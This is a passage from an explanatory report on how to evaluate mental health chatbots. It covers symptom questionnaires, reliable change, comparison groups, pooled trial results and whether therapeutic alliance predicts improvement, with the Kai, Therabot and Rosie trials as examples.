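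Even with names removed from a transcript, a student who writes about her role in the university orchestra and her father's arrest may be easy to recognise, and her father never agreed to take part. Coders should come from outside her department, and the service should publish counts and reworded examples instead of full transcripts. Hull and colleagues withheld their transcripts because the sample was small and the material was sensitive.

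Using an LLM judge can send the same conversations to another company. The service could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, as Herbener and colleagues did with their chatbot, though it would need to test that model's judgements separately. The service also needs a rule for what coders do when they find a student in danger, since they may be reading weeks after the student wrote. Because of this delay, coding cannot replace live crisis monitoring, and students should know that nobody is reading as they type.

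Some students may be more guarded if they know researchers will read what they write. The service already plans to ask students whether they held anything back from the chatbot, and it should compare the answers of those who agreed to share their transcripts with those of students who refused.

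## Measuring whether people get better

Coders can see in a transcript that the chatbot taught a student to test her anxious predictions, but not whether she was less anxious a month later. To find out, the counselling service in the invented trial has to ask both groups about their symptoms at the start and at week eight. Most chatbot trials do this with short questionnaires that people fill in themselves.

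### The PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHO-5

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Score | Usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, each from 0 to 3 | 0 to 27, higher is worse | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety, each from 0 to 3 | 0 to 21, higher is worse | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| WHO-5 | Five statements about feeling well, each from 0 to 5 | 0 to 100, higher is better | 50 or below suggests poor well-being |

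The PHQ-9 covers low mood, loss of interest, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feeling like a failure, poor concentration, moving unusually slowly or restlessly, and thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 covers nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worry about many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. Both cover the past two weeks.

A score of 10 or more on either questionnaire is a common reason for a clinician to look further, but it is not a diagnosis. Evaluators should state which severity bands they use, because published versions differ. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes PHQ-9 bands that overlap, so a score of 5 counts as both no depression and mild depression.

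A low total can also hide frequent thoughts of self-harm. A student who has these thoughts nearly every day (3 points) and three other symptoms on several days (1 point each) scores 6, which is in the mild band. Someone at the service therefore has to check the answer to the ninth question, which asks about these thoughts, on the day it arrives.

The WHO-5, a questionnaire from the World Health Organization, asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives over the past two weeks. The evaluator adds up the answers and multiplies the sum by 4, so a student who answers 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3 scores 44. The WHO-5 is especially useful for people with few symptoms, because someone who starts with a GAD-7 score of 2 can improve by only two points on that scale, however much better they feel.

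### What self-report misses

Suppose a student who dreads seminars stops going to them. Her GAD-7 score may well drop because she no longer spends the week worrying about them, but she is doing less with her life and may fail the course. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 each come with an extra question about how difficult the symptoms have made work, home life and getting along with people. The answer does not count towards the total score, and researchers often don't report it.

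The counselling service should report that answer, or use a questionnaire about functioning such as the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which has five items and is scored from 0 to 40. It could also check how many seminars students attended, with their permission.

Some symptoms on the PHQ-9 can have causes other than depression. A new mother who is exhausted, sleeps badly and eats at odd hours can score several points without being depressed.

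Students know which treatment they got, so those who hoped for the chatbot and got it may rate an equally good fortnight more positively than those who were disappointed. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, recommend adding clinicians' ratings and behavioural evidence. A clinician who interviews students without knowing their group cannot share their disappointment about it, though the students may reveal it during the interview.

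### Deciding whether one student has improved

A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely if there were no real difference. The 1.5-point difference in the invented trial is only just significant, because its confidence interval (about 0.1 to 2.9) barely excludes zero. Significance depends heavily on the size of the trial. With 1,000 students in each group, even a half-point difference, which hardly anyone would notice, would be significant.

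The minimal clinically important difference is the smallest change in a score that patients or clinicians consider worthwhile. Researchers often estimate it by asking people some weeks into treatment whether they feel better, then calculating how much scores changed among those who said "a little". Commonly quoted values are about 5 points on the PHQ-9, 4 on the GAD-7 and 10 on the WHO-5. These values are rough guides because people with severe symptoms may need a larger change before they notice it, and people who feel well now may not accurately remember how they felt when treatment began.

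Reliable change is a change in one person's score that is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. To calculate it for the GAD-7, suppose that students' scores at the start of the trial have a standard deviation of 4.5 and a test-retest reliability of 0.83:

typical error in one score = 4.5 × √(1 − 0.83) = 1.86

typical error in the difference between two scores = 1.86 × √2 = 2.62

threshold = 1.96 × 2.62 = 5.1

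The second line is larger than the first because both scores contain error. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. So if a student's anxiety has not changed, her two scores will differ by more than 5.1 points about one time in twenty. GAD-7 scores are whole numbers, so she has to improve by at least six points to pass the threshold. A student who starts at 14, for example, has to fall to 8 or lower.

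Remission means that few or no symptoms remain, and researchers often define it as a score below 5 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. Because it depends on the final score, someone who started with mild symptoms can reach it after only a small drop in their score.

| GAD-7 at start and week eight | Worthwhile fall (4 or more)? | Reliable change (more than 5.1)? | Remission (below 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, then 9 | Yes | No | No |
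| 14, then 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7, then 4 | No | No | Yes |
| 12, then 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6, then 12 | No | Yes, for the worse | No |

The student whose score fell from 14 to 9 may have improved by a worthwhile amount, but the questionnaire is too imprecise to establish that from two scores. A third score a few weeks later would help.

The threshold for reliable change depends on the standard deviation and reliability used to calculate it. With the standard deviation of 5 and reliability of 0.8 from the earlier example of measurement error, the threshold would be 6.2 points, and the student whose score fell from 14 to 8 would not meet it. England's NHS talking therapies programme uses a threshold of only 4 points on the GAD-7, which both students would meet. An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could make the same chatbot look better or worse, so the service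 should set it before the trial.

### Judging a difference between groups

A worthwhile change is 4 points on one person's score. The 1.5-point difference between the groups is an average over people who may have responded very differently, so the fact that it is below 4 points doesn't show that the chatbot is useless.

Suppose the chatbot lowered every student's score by 1.5 points more than the e-book would have. Probably nobody would notice. Now suppose it lowered the scores of 25 students by an extra six points each and made no difference to the other 75. The average is again 1.5 points (25 × 6 / 100), but a quarter of the students have benefited substantially.

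The two figures also measure different things. A student's fall in score includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the e-book group's improvement removes much of this, so a difference between groups will nearly always be smaller than the change patients notice in themselves.

The service can count the students in each group who reliably improved. If individual changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 38 of the 100 chatbot students and 27 of the 100 e-book students would pass the threshold. The difference, 11 extra students in 100, is a better estimate of the chatbot's contribution than the 38% of users who reliably improved, though a company could truthfully advertise the 38%.

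Even that estimate is less certain than the difference in averages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 24 students, because sorting people into improved and not improved discards information about how much each person changed. The service should therefore use average scores for its main test and proportions to explain what the result means for students. It should count reliable worsening in the same way, since an average can improve while some people deteriorate.

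*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* shows how much one person can affect the average in a small study. Depression scores among the 15 mothers who used the chatbot fell by an average of 0.67 points, but one woman's score rose from 4 to 12. Without her, the average fall would have been about 1.3 points. An evaluator should find out what happened to her, regardless of the average.

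### What the comparison group does to the answer

The same pilot study randomly assigned its 28 mothers to Rosie, a chatbot about maternal health, or to a book club. After three months, anxiety had fallen by an average of 2.00 points on the GAD-7 in the Rosie group (P = .02) and 1.46 points in the book club (P = .11). Only the fall in the Rosie group was statistically significant.

The falls in the Rosie and book club groups differed by only about half a point, and a direct test found no significant difference between them (P = .65). Although only the Rosie group's fall was significant, the results do not show that Rosie worked better than the book club. Without the book club as a comparison, readers would have credited Rosie with the whole fall.

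In the best-known trial of an LLM therapy chatbot, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth randomly assigned 210 adults to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. The participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth announced that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns.

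These percentages describe people who used Therabot, but the waiting-list group improved too. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports that depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list at four weeks. At eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. The waiting-list group had therefore improved about half as much as the Therabot group by eight weeks, though the difference of 3.7 points is still large for a chatbot trial. The percentages for the three conditions are also hard to compare with each other because they come from different questionnaires.

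Being on a waiting list can itself affect people, because they know they are missing something and some may put off looking for other help until their turn comes. The Therabot group also had attention from the researchers, who monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger or Therabot replied badly. The trial gives good reason to think that people with symptoms do better with supervised access to Therabot than with nothing, but it cannot separate the effect of Therabot's therapeutic content from that of the hope and attention that came with it. Therabot users' alliance scores averaged about 3.6, close to Wysa's.

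### Chatbots against a book or a writing task

With an active comparator, both groups have something to do. Karkosz and colleagues, who compared the Polish chatbot Fido with a self-help book, had predicted that Fido would do better. Over two weeks, average PHQ-9 scores fell from 9.97 to 7.64 in the Fido group and from 11.87 to 9.11 in the book group, falls of 2.3 and 2.8 points. A month later the scores were 7.22 and 9.50. Judging from the spread of the published results, the margin of error for the difference in the two-week falls was roughly 1.7 points either way. (The published worry scores are a misprint, since they repeat the PHQ-9 scores.)

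The book was a demanding comparison. Karkosz and colleagues used chapters of *Mind Over Mood*, a well-known CBT workbook with exercises. They point out that in Woebot's first trial, where the chatbot did better, the comparison group received material that mostly explained depression and gave people little to practise. In their own trial, they also emailed both groups every few days to ask how much time they had spent, which probably reminded participants to carry on. Readers of a self-help book do not normally get such reminders.

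Karkosz and colleagues see it as an advantage that Fido's users spent an average of 79 minutes on the program, compared with 118 minutes for readers of the book. It would be one if the results were equally good, but the trial was too small to establish that they were. It also had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much either treatment helped. Scores barely changed between screening and the start of the trial, which makes it less likely that participants were simply recovering with time.

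Fido's users reported a weak alliance, averaging 2.71 on the WAI-SR, and complained most often that it failed to understand what they meant. Frequent users became less lonely, but the researchers found this only after splitting users into two groups by how often they used Fido. People who were becoming less lonely may also have had more energy to use it. In interviews, some participants said that using Fido had encouraged them to start therapy with a person, a benefit that the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 don't measure.

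He, Yang and colleagues' trial of the chatbot XiaoE had a more favourable result. Its 148 students started with an average PHQ-9 score of 10.02. One group used XiaoE, one read an e-book about living with depression and a daily article, and one talked to Xiaoai, a general-purpose chatbot, about set topics such as self-esteem. After a week, depression scores were lower in the XiaoE group than in either of the others, and a smaller difference remained after a month. Because the Xiaoai group also had a chatbot to talk to, the difference between those two groups suggests that XiaoE's CBT modules had a benefit beyond that of conversation alone.

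The size of that effect is less clear. The researchers report d = 0.51 at one week and 0.31 at one month, but they calculated these values from a test of all three groups together, so the values are not comparable with a d for two groups. The treatment also lasted only a week, and at the end students described their previous two weeks, half of which came before they started using XiaoE.

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) tested a single conversation with Amanda, of up to half an hour, about a problem in the user's relationship. The comparison was a writing task in which people described a recent disagreement with their partner, then reconsidered it from the viewpoint of a neutral outsider who wanted the best for both. Of the 258 participants, 240 also responded to the follow-up two weeks later.

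Both groups improved on 13 of 14 outcomes, including relationship satisfaction and individual well-being. The researchers had predicted that Amanda would do better, but the groups differed clearly on only two points. Straight after the session, Amanda's users reported less of a pattern in which one partner demands and the other withdraws. The writing group was less distressed about the problem overall. Chance alone can easily produce a difference or two among 14 outcomes. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant about half the time even if the treatments were identical.

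Amanda's ratings were high, averaging 4.19 out of 5 for usability and 4.75 out of 6 for alliance. An evaluator with only those ratings might have expected Amanda to outperform a writing task that requires only a pen and instructions.

The comparison may even have favoured Amanda slightly. The researchers left out 61 people who had started the survey, some because they had not finished their conversation with Amanda or could not open it. If frustrated users are more likely to give up, removing them makes the remaining group look more successful. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the treatment. He, Yang and colleagues reported such an analysis, and the counselling service should also keep students who abandon the chatbot in its analysis.

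A chatbot can show an advantage even over an active comparator. In a trial of the LLM chatbot Kai, university students who used it had lower anxiety scores at 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

### A year with new and expectant mothers

Most of these trials lasted weeks. Gallagher reports a larger trial of Rosie, now with generated replies, in which Norell and colleagues followed 400 people in the United States for a year. Participants were pregnant or had a baby younger than six months, and most belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. Half received access to Rosie, and half joined a club that sent them a children's book every month and let them contact the study's staff.

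After 12 months, the Rosie group's GAD-7 scores were 0.10 points higher than the book club's (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96), and its PHQ-9 scores were 0.23 points lower (−1.05 to 0.59). These narrow intervals make it unlikely that Rosie lowered the average score on either questionnaire by much more than a point in this population.

The participants had few symptoms at the start, however. Their median scores were 2 on the GAD-7 and 3 on the PHQ-9, so at least half of them could not have improved by more than two points on the first or three on the second (a floor effect). The trial is good evidence against offering Rosie to all new mothers to reduce average anxiety or depression, but weak evidence about mothers who are already depressed.

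The trial also provides little evidence about prevention. At the end, moderate or severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group as in the book club group, but the confidence interval, from 0.70 to 2.36, is consistent with either a useful reduction or a considerable increase. The book club may also have helped its members a little, through the books or the contact with staff, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

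Almost everyone in the Rosie group (98.4%) asked it at least one question, so the result can't be explained by people ignoring it. The researchers did give them another motive to ask by paying 50 cents a question, up to $45. Those who used Rosie more had GAD-7 scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less. Anxious mothers may simply have had more questions, and the researchers warn against treating the link as causal.

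### What the trials show when pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into a weighted average, in which larger trials usually count for more. The average is often a Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples. Negative values here mean fewer symptoms with a chatbot.

Shao and colleagues searched for trials in university students up to August 2026 and grouped the comparisons by what the chatbot was tested against. Chatbots had a small to moderate advantage over waiting lists or low-intensity materials, such as an information e-book, for both depression and anxiety. They had no clear advantage over another chatbot, but only two trials made that comparison. Both tested MYLO, a scripted chatbot that helps people think through problems, against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The averages slightly favour ELIZA, but the intervals are so wide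 that either program could be much better.

Other recent meta-analyses pool different comparison groups. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 trials of CBT chatbots in adults with at least mild symptoms. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of chatbots that generate their replies. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) covers ten trials for depression and eight for anxiety.

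| Chatbots and comparison | Depression (95% confidence interval) | Anxiety (95% confidence interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; waiting list or low-intensity materials | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) | Shao and colleagues |
| Students; another chatbot | 0.17 (−0.58 to 0.91) | 0.19 (−0.56 to 0.94) | Shao and colleagues |
| CBT chatbots; active and passive controls together | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.40) | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.14) | Gong, Yao and colleagues |
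| Generative chatbots; controls pooled | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) | Yesil |
| AI-based CBT chatbots; controls pooled | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* |

Leaving aside the two trials against ELIZA, the estimates for anxiety range from an advantage of about two points on the GAD-7 to almost none, assuming a standard deviation of 5 points. The intervals of the highest and lowest estimates do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. They combine different trials, with different users and comparison groups. For example, the estimate for students against a waiting list or low-intensity materials includes the 995-participant Kai trial.

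Outside the student trials, the evidence is more favourable for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026), which pooled 15 trials, also found an effect on depression but no significant effect on generalised anxiety after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for trials with disappointing results to go unpublished. This may be because many trials recruited people for their depression, some of whom had little anxiety to reduce. The counselling service is treating anxiety, so it should not base its expectations on the results for depression.

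The trials of generative chatbots also don't show that LLMs have made treatment more effective. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials from 2016 to 2024 that found effects of −0.26 for depression and −0.19 for anxiety, about the same as Yesil reports for generative chatbots. This comparison is crude, since the participants and comparison groups differ between meta-analyses. Scripted chatbots are also a weak benchmark, since *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* found that they had only a small effect on depression even against groups that received nothing (g = 0.29 in the chatbots' favour).

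A confidence interval for an average can make the evidence look more settled than it is. Gong, Yao and colleagues also give a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably lie. For depression it runs from −1.23, a very large benefit, to 0.13, a slight disadvantage. For anxiety it runs from −0.67 to 0.15. The prediction interval is the better guide to what a counselling service might get from one chatbot, because the service's situation is closer to a new trial than to the average of the 29 old ones.

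The benefits may also shrink after treatment ends. At follow-up, Gong, Yao and colleagues' estimate for depression had weakened from −0.55 to −0.32, and their estimate for anxiety (−0.19) was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Some of the averages depend on the statistical method or on a single trial. Yesil reports that a stricter calculation widened the interval for generative chatbots' effect on depression to between −0.46 and 0.04, which includes zero. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) pooled 11 trials and found an effect of −0.46 (interval −1.02 to 0.10). It also reports a P value of .01, which cannot come from the same test as that interval, because an interval that includes zero means a P value above .05. Removing Woebot's first trial cut the share of variation due to real differences between trials from 87% to 60%.

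Many of the trials are also weak. In the meta-analysis that Yesil summarises, 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Weak trials usually exaggerate benefits, for example by excluding participants who dropped out. In the pooled analysis of 15 CBT trials, however, the better studies had larger effects, so not every average is necessarily too high.

Shao and colleagues list ten main trials in students but could use only six in their averages. Results from the other four, including the trials of Woebot and XiaoE, were not published in a form that could be combined. The counselling service can avoid this problem by publishing the average, the standard deviation and the number of students for each group at each time point.

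The Fido trial is a closer precedent than any comparison with a waiting list, because the e-book teaches the same CBT techniques as the chatbot. The service should be prepared for a difference smaller than the 1.5 points in the invented result, and perhaps for none. A result near zero would still be useful if the interval were narrow, because an e-book costs little to hand out and never needs retesting after an update.

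## Testing whether alliance and empathy predict improvement

By week eight, the counselling service in the invented trial will know whether the chatbot group became less anxious than the e-book group, and it will have the chatbot students' ratings of alliance and perceived empathy. If students with a strong alliance tend to improve more, the service could use early ratings to find students who may need other help. Developers could also help students by strengthening the alliance if it causes the improvement, but that causal claim needs much better evidence.

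### What research on human therapists has found

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients. The average correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299, as reported in *Psychotherapy Works*). It was almost the same, 0.275, in 23 studies of internet-based psychotherapy. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) found a similar average correlation, about 0.28, between therapists' empathy and outcome.

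Alliance is therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278² = 0.077). The other 92% reflects other factors, including patients' circumstances and random error in the questionnaires. If both scores follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have a better-than-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. This difference matters across thousands of patients but is too small to predict an individual patient's outcome reliably.

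Patients who find their therapist empathic also tend to report a stronger alliance, according to *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2016). The 8% for alliance and the 8% for empathy therefore overlap and do not add up to 16%.

In human therapy, differences between therapists may explain some of the correlation between alliance and improvement. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. However, *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found no such advantage for therapists whose clients generally rated the alliance highly, although individual clients' ratings were linked to their outcomes.

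When everyone in a study uses the same chatbot, differences in their alliance scores come from the users and their conversations. A correlation between alliance and improvement among these users cannot show whether a different chatbot that people formed stronger alliances with would be a more effective treatment.

### Results from apps and chatbots

The evidence is weaker and less consistent for software without a therapist. *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps* (Tong, Lederman and colleagues, 2022) found only two studies that had tested whether alliance predicts clinical outcomes.

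Goldberg and colleagues used the D-WAI to measure alliance in a trial of a meditation app with 314 participants. Alliance in weeks three and four predicted distress after the program, with standardised coefficients of −0.17 and −0.13, but alliance in weeks one and two did not. A coefficient of −0.17 means that people whose alliance was one standard deviation higher were on average 0.17 standard deviations less distressed afterwards. If these were simple correlations, they would account for about 3% and 2% of the variance in distress.

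People may need a few weeks with an app before they can judge it, which would explain why only the later ratings predicted distress. But some users may already have felt calmer by week three and credited the app for it. Tong and colleagues add that such correlations could arise by chance, and doubt that the D-WAI's six items cover the alliance adequately.

Clarke and colleagues studied 90 people who used myCompass, an automated self-help program, and found no significant correlation between alliance and clinical outcomes. People with stronger alliances used the program more (correlations of 0.32 to 0.38). A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.28 about one time in four, so the link between alliance and outcomes could still be as strong as in human therapy. Tong and colleagues also describe the study inconsistently. They write elsewhere that its scores for tasks and goals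 correlated moderately with outcomes, but they describe the questionnaire as having no such scores.

Results are also mixed when a therapist is involved. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study in which alliance at week six predicted outcomes in face-to-face therapy but not in a treatment that combined therapy with technology. Another study found a link between alliance and outcomes in combined treatment but not in face-to-face therapy.

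Many chatbot studies report alliance and symptoms without testing whether the two are related. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that Therabot's users had improved and that their alliance with it was comparable to what patients report with human therapists. Both average results could be the same even if the users who felt closest to Therabot had improved least.

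Comparisons between trials show no clear pattern either. Fido's users reported a weak alliance and Amanda's a strong one, but neither chatbot clearly outperformed its active comparator on symptoms or general well-being. There is even less evidence about perceived empathy, and Spring Health's two-week study had mixed results on it.

### The Kai trial

The trial of Kai, an LLM chatbot used through WhatsApp or iMessage, tested the link between alliance and improvement in a much larger group. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai (336 students), group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328). A psychologist led the group therapy in weekly 90-minute sessions of about 20 students. Kai combined open conversation with exercises from CBT and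 other therapies, and clinicians reviewed messages that its software flagged as risky.

| Outcome at 12 weeks | Kai compared with group therapy (95% confidence interval) | Kai compared with the waiting list (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.17 (−2.67 to −1.67) | −2.15 (−2.65 to −1.65) |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | No clear difference | −1.99 (−2.63 to −1.35) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 5.72 higher (2.71 to 8.73) | 9.16 higher (6.14 to 12.18) |
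| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 977 students from the same trial. The two papers share their authors, treatments and dates, and the July paper's registration number belongs to an entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), which lists 995 participants. Shao and colleagues also count the two reports as one study. The two papers' results differ slightly (the advantage over group therapy on the GAD-7 is 2.10 points in the July paper), but counting both would give one trial twice its proper weight.

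In the July paper, average GAD-7 scores fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai, but rose from 7.47 to 8.65 with group therapy and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's advantage over each of the other groups therefore came from students in those groups getting worse. Shoshani told HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that the trial took place during prolonged stress in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough for some students. Kai may have done more to prevent anxiety from rising than to relieve the anxiety students already had.

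Kai's advantage over group therapy is less impressive than it sounds, because the group sessions did no better than the waiting list at reducing anxiety. Yet 91.1% of the students in group therapy called the sessions helpful, and 87.7% said they had learned new ways to cope. The sessions did appear to help with depression, at least until the 12 weeks ended.

Three months later, Kai's users still had lower anxiety than the other two groups, by 1.58 and 2.01 points. But only 629 of the 977 students answered that survey, so these differences are less certain than the earlier ones.

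Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. The July paper reports two safeguards: an assistant with no ties to the company randomly assigned the students, and the data analysts did not know which group was which. The paper also describes the trial as pre-registered, but it was registered on 12 May 2025, after data collection began on 10 April, though well before any student could have finished the 12 weeks.

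### The link between Kai's alliance scores and improvement

In the April paper, Shoshani and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once. Alliance had a standardised coefficient of 0.31 (0.16 to 0.43) with engagement and −0.58 (−0.69 to −0.46) with symptoms. The symptom coefficient is negative because students who reported a stronger alliance had larger falls in symptoms. If −0.58 were a simple correlation, alliance would be associated with about 34% of the variation in improvement, four times the figure for human therapy.

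The questionnaire and its timing may explain some of this gap. According to ISRCTN, the researchers planned to measure alliance by having students rate Kai's competence and empathy on a scale adapted from one for rating counsellors. That is closer to perceived empathy than to agreement on goals and tasks. They planned to use the scale only at three months, alongside the final symptom questionnaires. If they kept to this plan, students already knew how they felt after 12 weeks of using Kai when they rated it.

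Alliance also doesn't seem to explain why Kai did better than group therapy. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that students rated Kai about as warm and professional as the human therapists. If so, the difference in anxiety probably came from something else, such as Kai's availability at any hour.

| Treatment | When people rated the alliance | Link with improvement |
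|---|---|---|
| Human therapy, 295 studies | Mostly once, during therapy | Correlation of 0.278 |
| Meditation app | Weeks one and two | No clear link |
| Meditation app | Weeks three and four | Coefficients of 0.17 and 0.13 |
| myCompass | After treatment, for at least some scores | No significant correlation |
| Kai | Planned for three months, with the final symptom scores | Coefficient of 0.58 |

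The table leaves out the minus signs, so positive numbers mean that a stronger alliance was associated with a better outcome. The coefficients come from different statistical models, so only large differences between them are informative.

### Lonely students and the number of messages

The July paper examines moderators, which are characteristics that change the size of a treatment's effect. Compared with the waiting list, Kai lowered GAD-7 scores by 2.92 points among very lonely students but by only 1.14 points among the least lonely. Its effect on anxiety was also somewhat larger among students who had little social support or felt insecure in close relationships.

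These comparisons keep some of the benefit of random assignment, because they compare lonely students who used Kai with lonely students on the waiting list. But loneliness was not randomly assigned, and lonely students started in poorer mental health, so they had more room to improve. Group therapy also reduced anxiety more among lonelier students, so the pattern may have little to do with feeling close to a chatbot.

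The loneliest students wrote about 2,490 words a week to Kai, twice as many as the least lonely (1,217). Shoshani and colleagues therefore tested for mediation, a causal chain in which one factor changes a second, which then changes the outcome. They combined loneliness, low support and insecure attachment into one measure of vulnerability, and counted each student's messages.

vulnerability to messages: 0.41

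messages to change in anxiety: −0.44

indirect link, through messages: 0.41 × −0.44 = −0.18

direct link, with messages taken into account: −0.02

The indirect and direct links add up to −0.20, close to the overall association of −0.22 that the paper reports. The number of messages therefore accounts for nearly all of the association between vulnerability and improvement, which the researchers call full mediation. They had not planned this analysis and advise caution.

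The calculation assumes that sending messages reduced anxiety. Random assignment determined who could use Kai, but the students decided how much to write. Students who found an exercise helpful might have kept writing, while those who felt no better might have stopped. A model in which improvement leads to more messages could fit the same data.

The messages also seem to explain little of the link between alliance and improvement. Multiplying the April paper's coefficient for alliance and engagement by the July paper's coefficient for messages and anxiety gives 0.31 × −0.44, or −0.14, about a quarter of the −0.58 link. This estimate is rough because the coefficients come from two different models. The rest of the link could arise because feeling supported helps directly, or because students who recovered gave Kai higher ratings.

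### Why a strong correlation can mislead

**Feeling better can raise the ratings.** Suppose alliance has no effect on anxiety, but students rate the chatbot 0.4 points higher on the WAI-SR for every five points their GAD-7 score falls. If the standard deviation is 5 points for improvement and 0.8 for alliance, the correlation is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. So a modest effect of improvement on ratings would be enough to produce a correlation almost as large as Kai's coefficient.

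**The same person answers both questionnaires.** Someone in a good mood may report less anxiety and also rate the chatbot more highly. General liking for the chatbot can also affect several ratings at once. In the smoking study by He and colleagues, people who thought the chatbot communicated competently also rated it higher on alliance (a correlation of 0.57 after the second session) and empathy (0.52). Some of this agreement may be justified, but these smokers had also overlooked the chatbot's mistakes.

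**A third factor may affect both alliance and improvement.** Hopeful students, for example, may warm to a chatbot quickly and also recover quickly. Psychotherapy researchers have the same concern about alliance with human therapists. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate over whether alliance is only a by-product of what patients are like at the start and what else happens during treatment.

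The GAD-7 covers the previous two weeks, so if users complete it on the same day as an alliance questionnaire, some of the improvement it records came before the alliance rating. But if an evaluator measures alliance only once, in the first few days, users may be rating their expectations of the chatbot.

**People without the chatbot have no alliance score.** Students on the waiting list cannot rate how well they and Kai agree on goals, so the alliance analysis leaves them out and compares Kai's users with one another. These users differ in many ways that random assignment did not balance, so the alliance result has the weaknesses of an observational study even though it comes from a randomised trial.

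### Measuring alliance before the improvement

An evaluator can reduce the problem of reverse causation by measuring alliance early and adjusting for any improvement so far. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues did this with an internet program for depression, used alongside usual treatment. People who reported a stronger alliance after three weeks improved more, and the link remained significant after the researchers adjusted for early symptom changes. Hopefulness could still explain the link, and the usual treatment may have contributed.

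Repeated measurements allow evaluators to compare each person's scores over time. Suppose a student's WAI-SR score is usually about 3.5 but rises to 4.0 in week four. The evaluator can check whether her anxiety in week six is lower than usual for her. A student who gives everything high marks and is seldom anxious would strengthen the correlation across students, but would not affect the comparison within each student unless her scores changed.

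Within-person comparisons have supported a role for alliance in human therapy. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* summarises a meta-analysis of the first seven sessions, which found that alliance and symptoms were linked in both directions within the same patients. A better alliance may therefore reduce symptoms, and relief from symptoms may improve the alliance. But these comparisons cannot rule out temporary causes that affect both, such as the end of exams, which could make a student less anxious and more patient with a chatbot.

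### Randomly assigning the chatbot's manner

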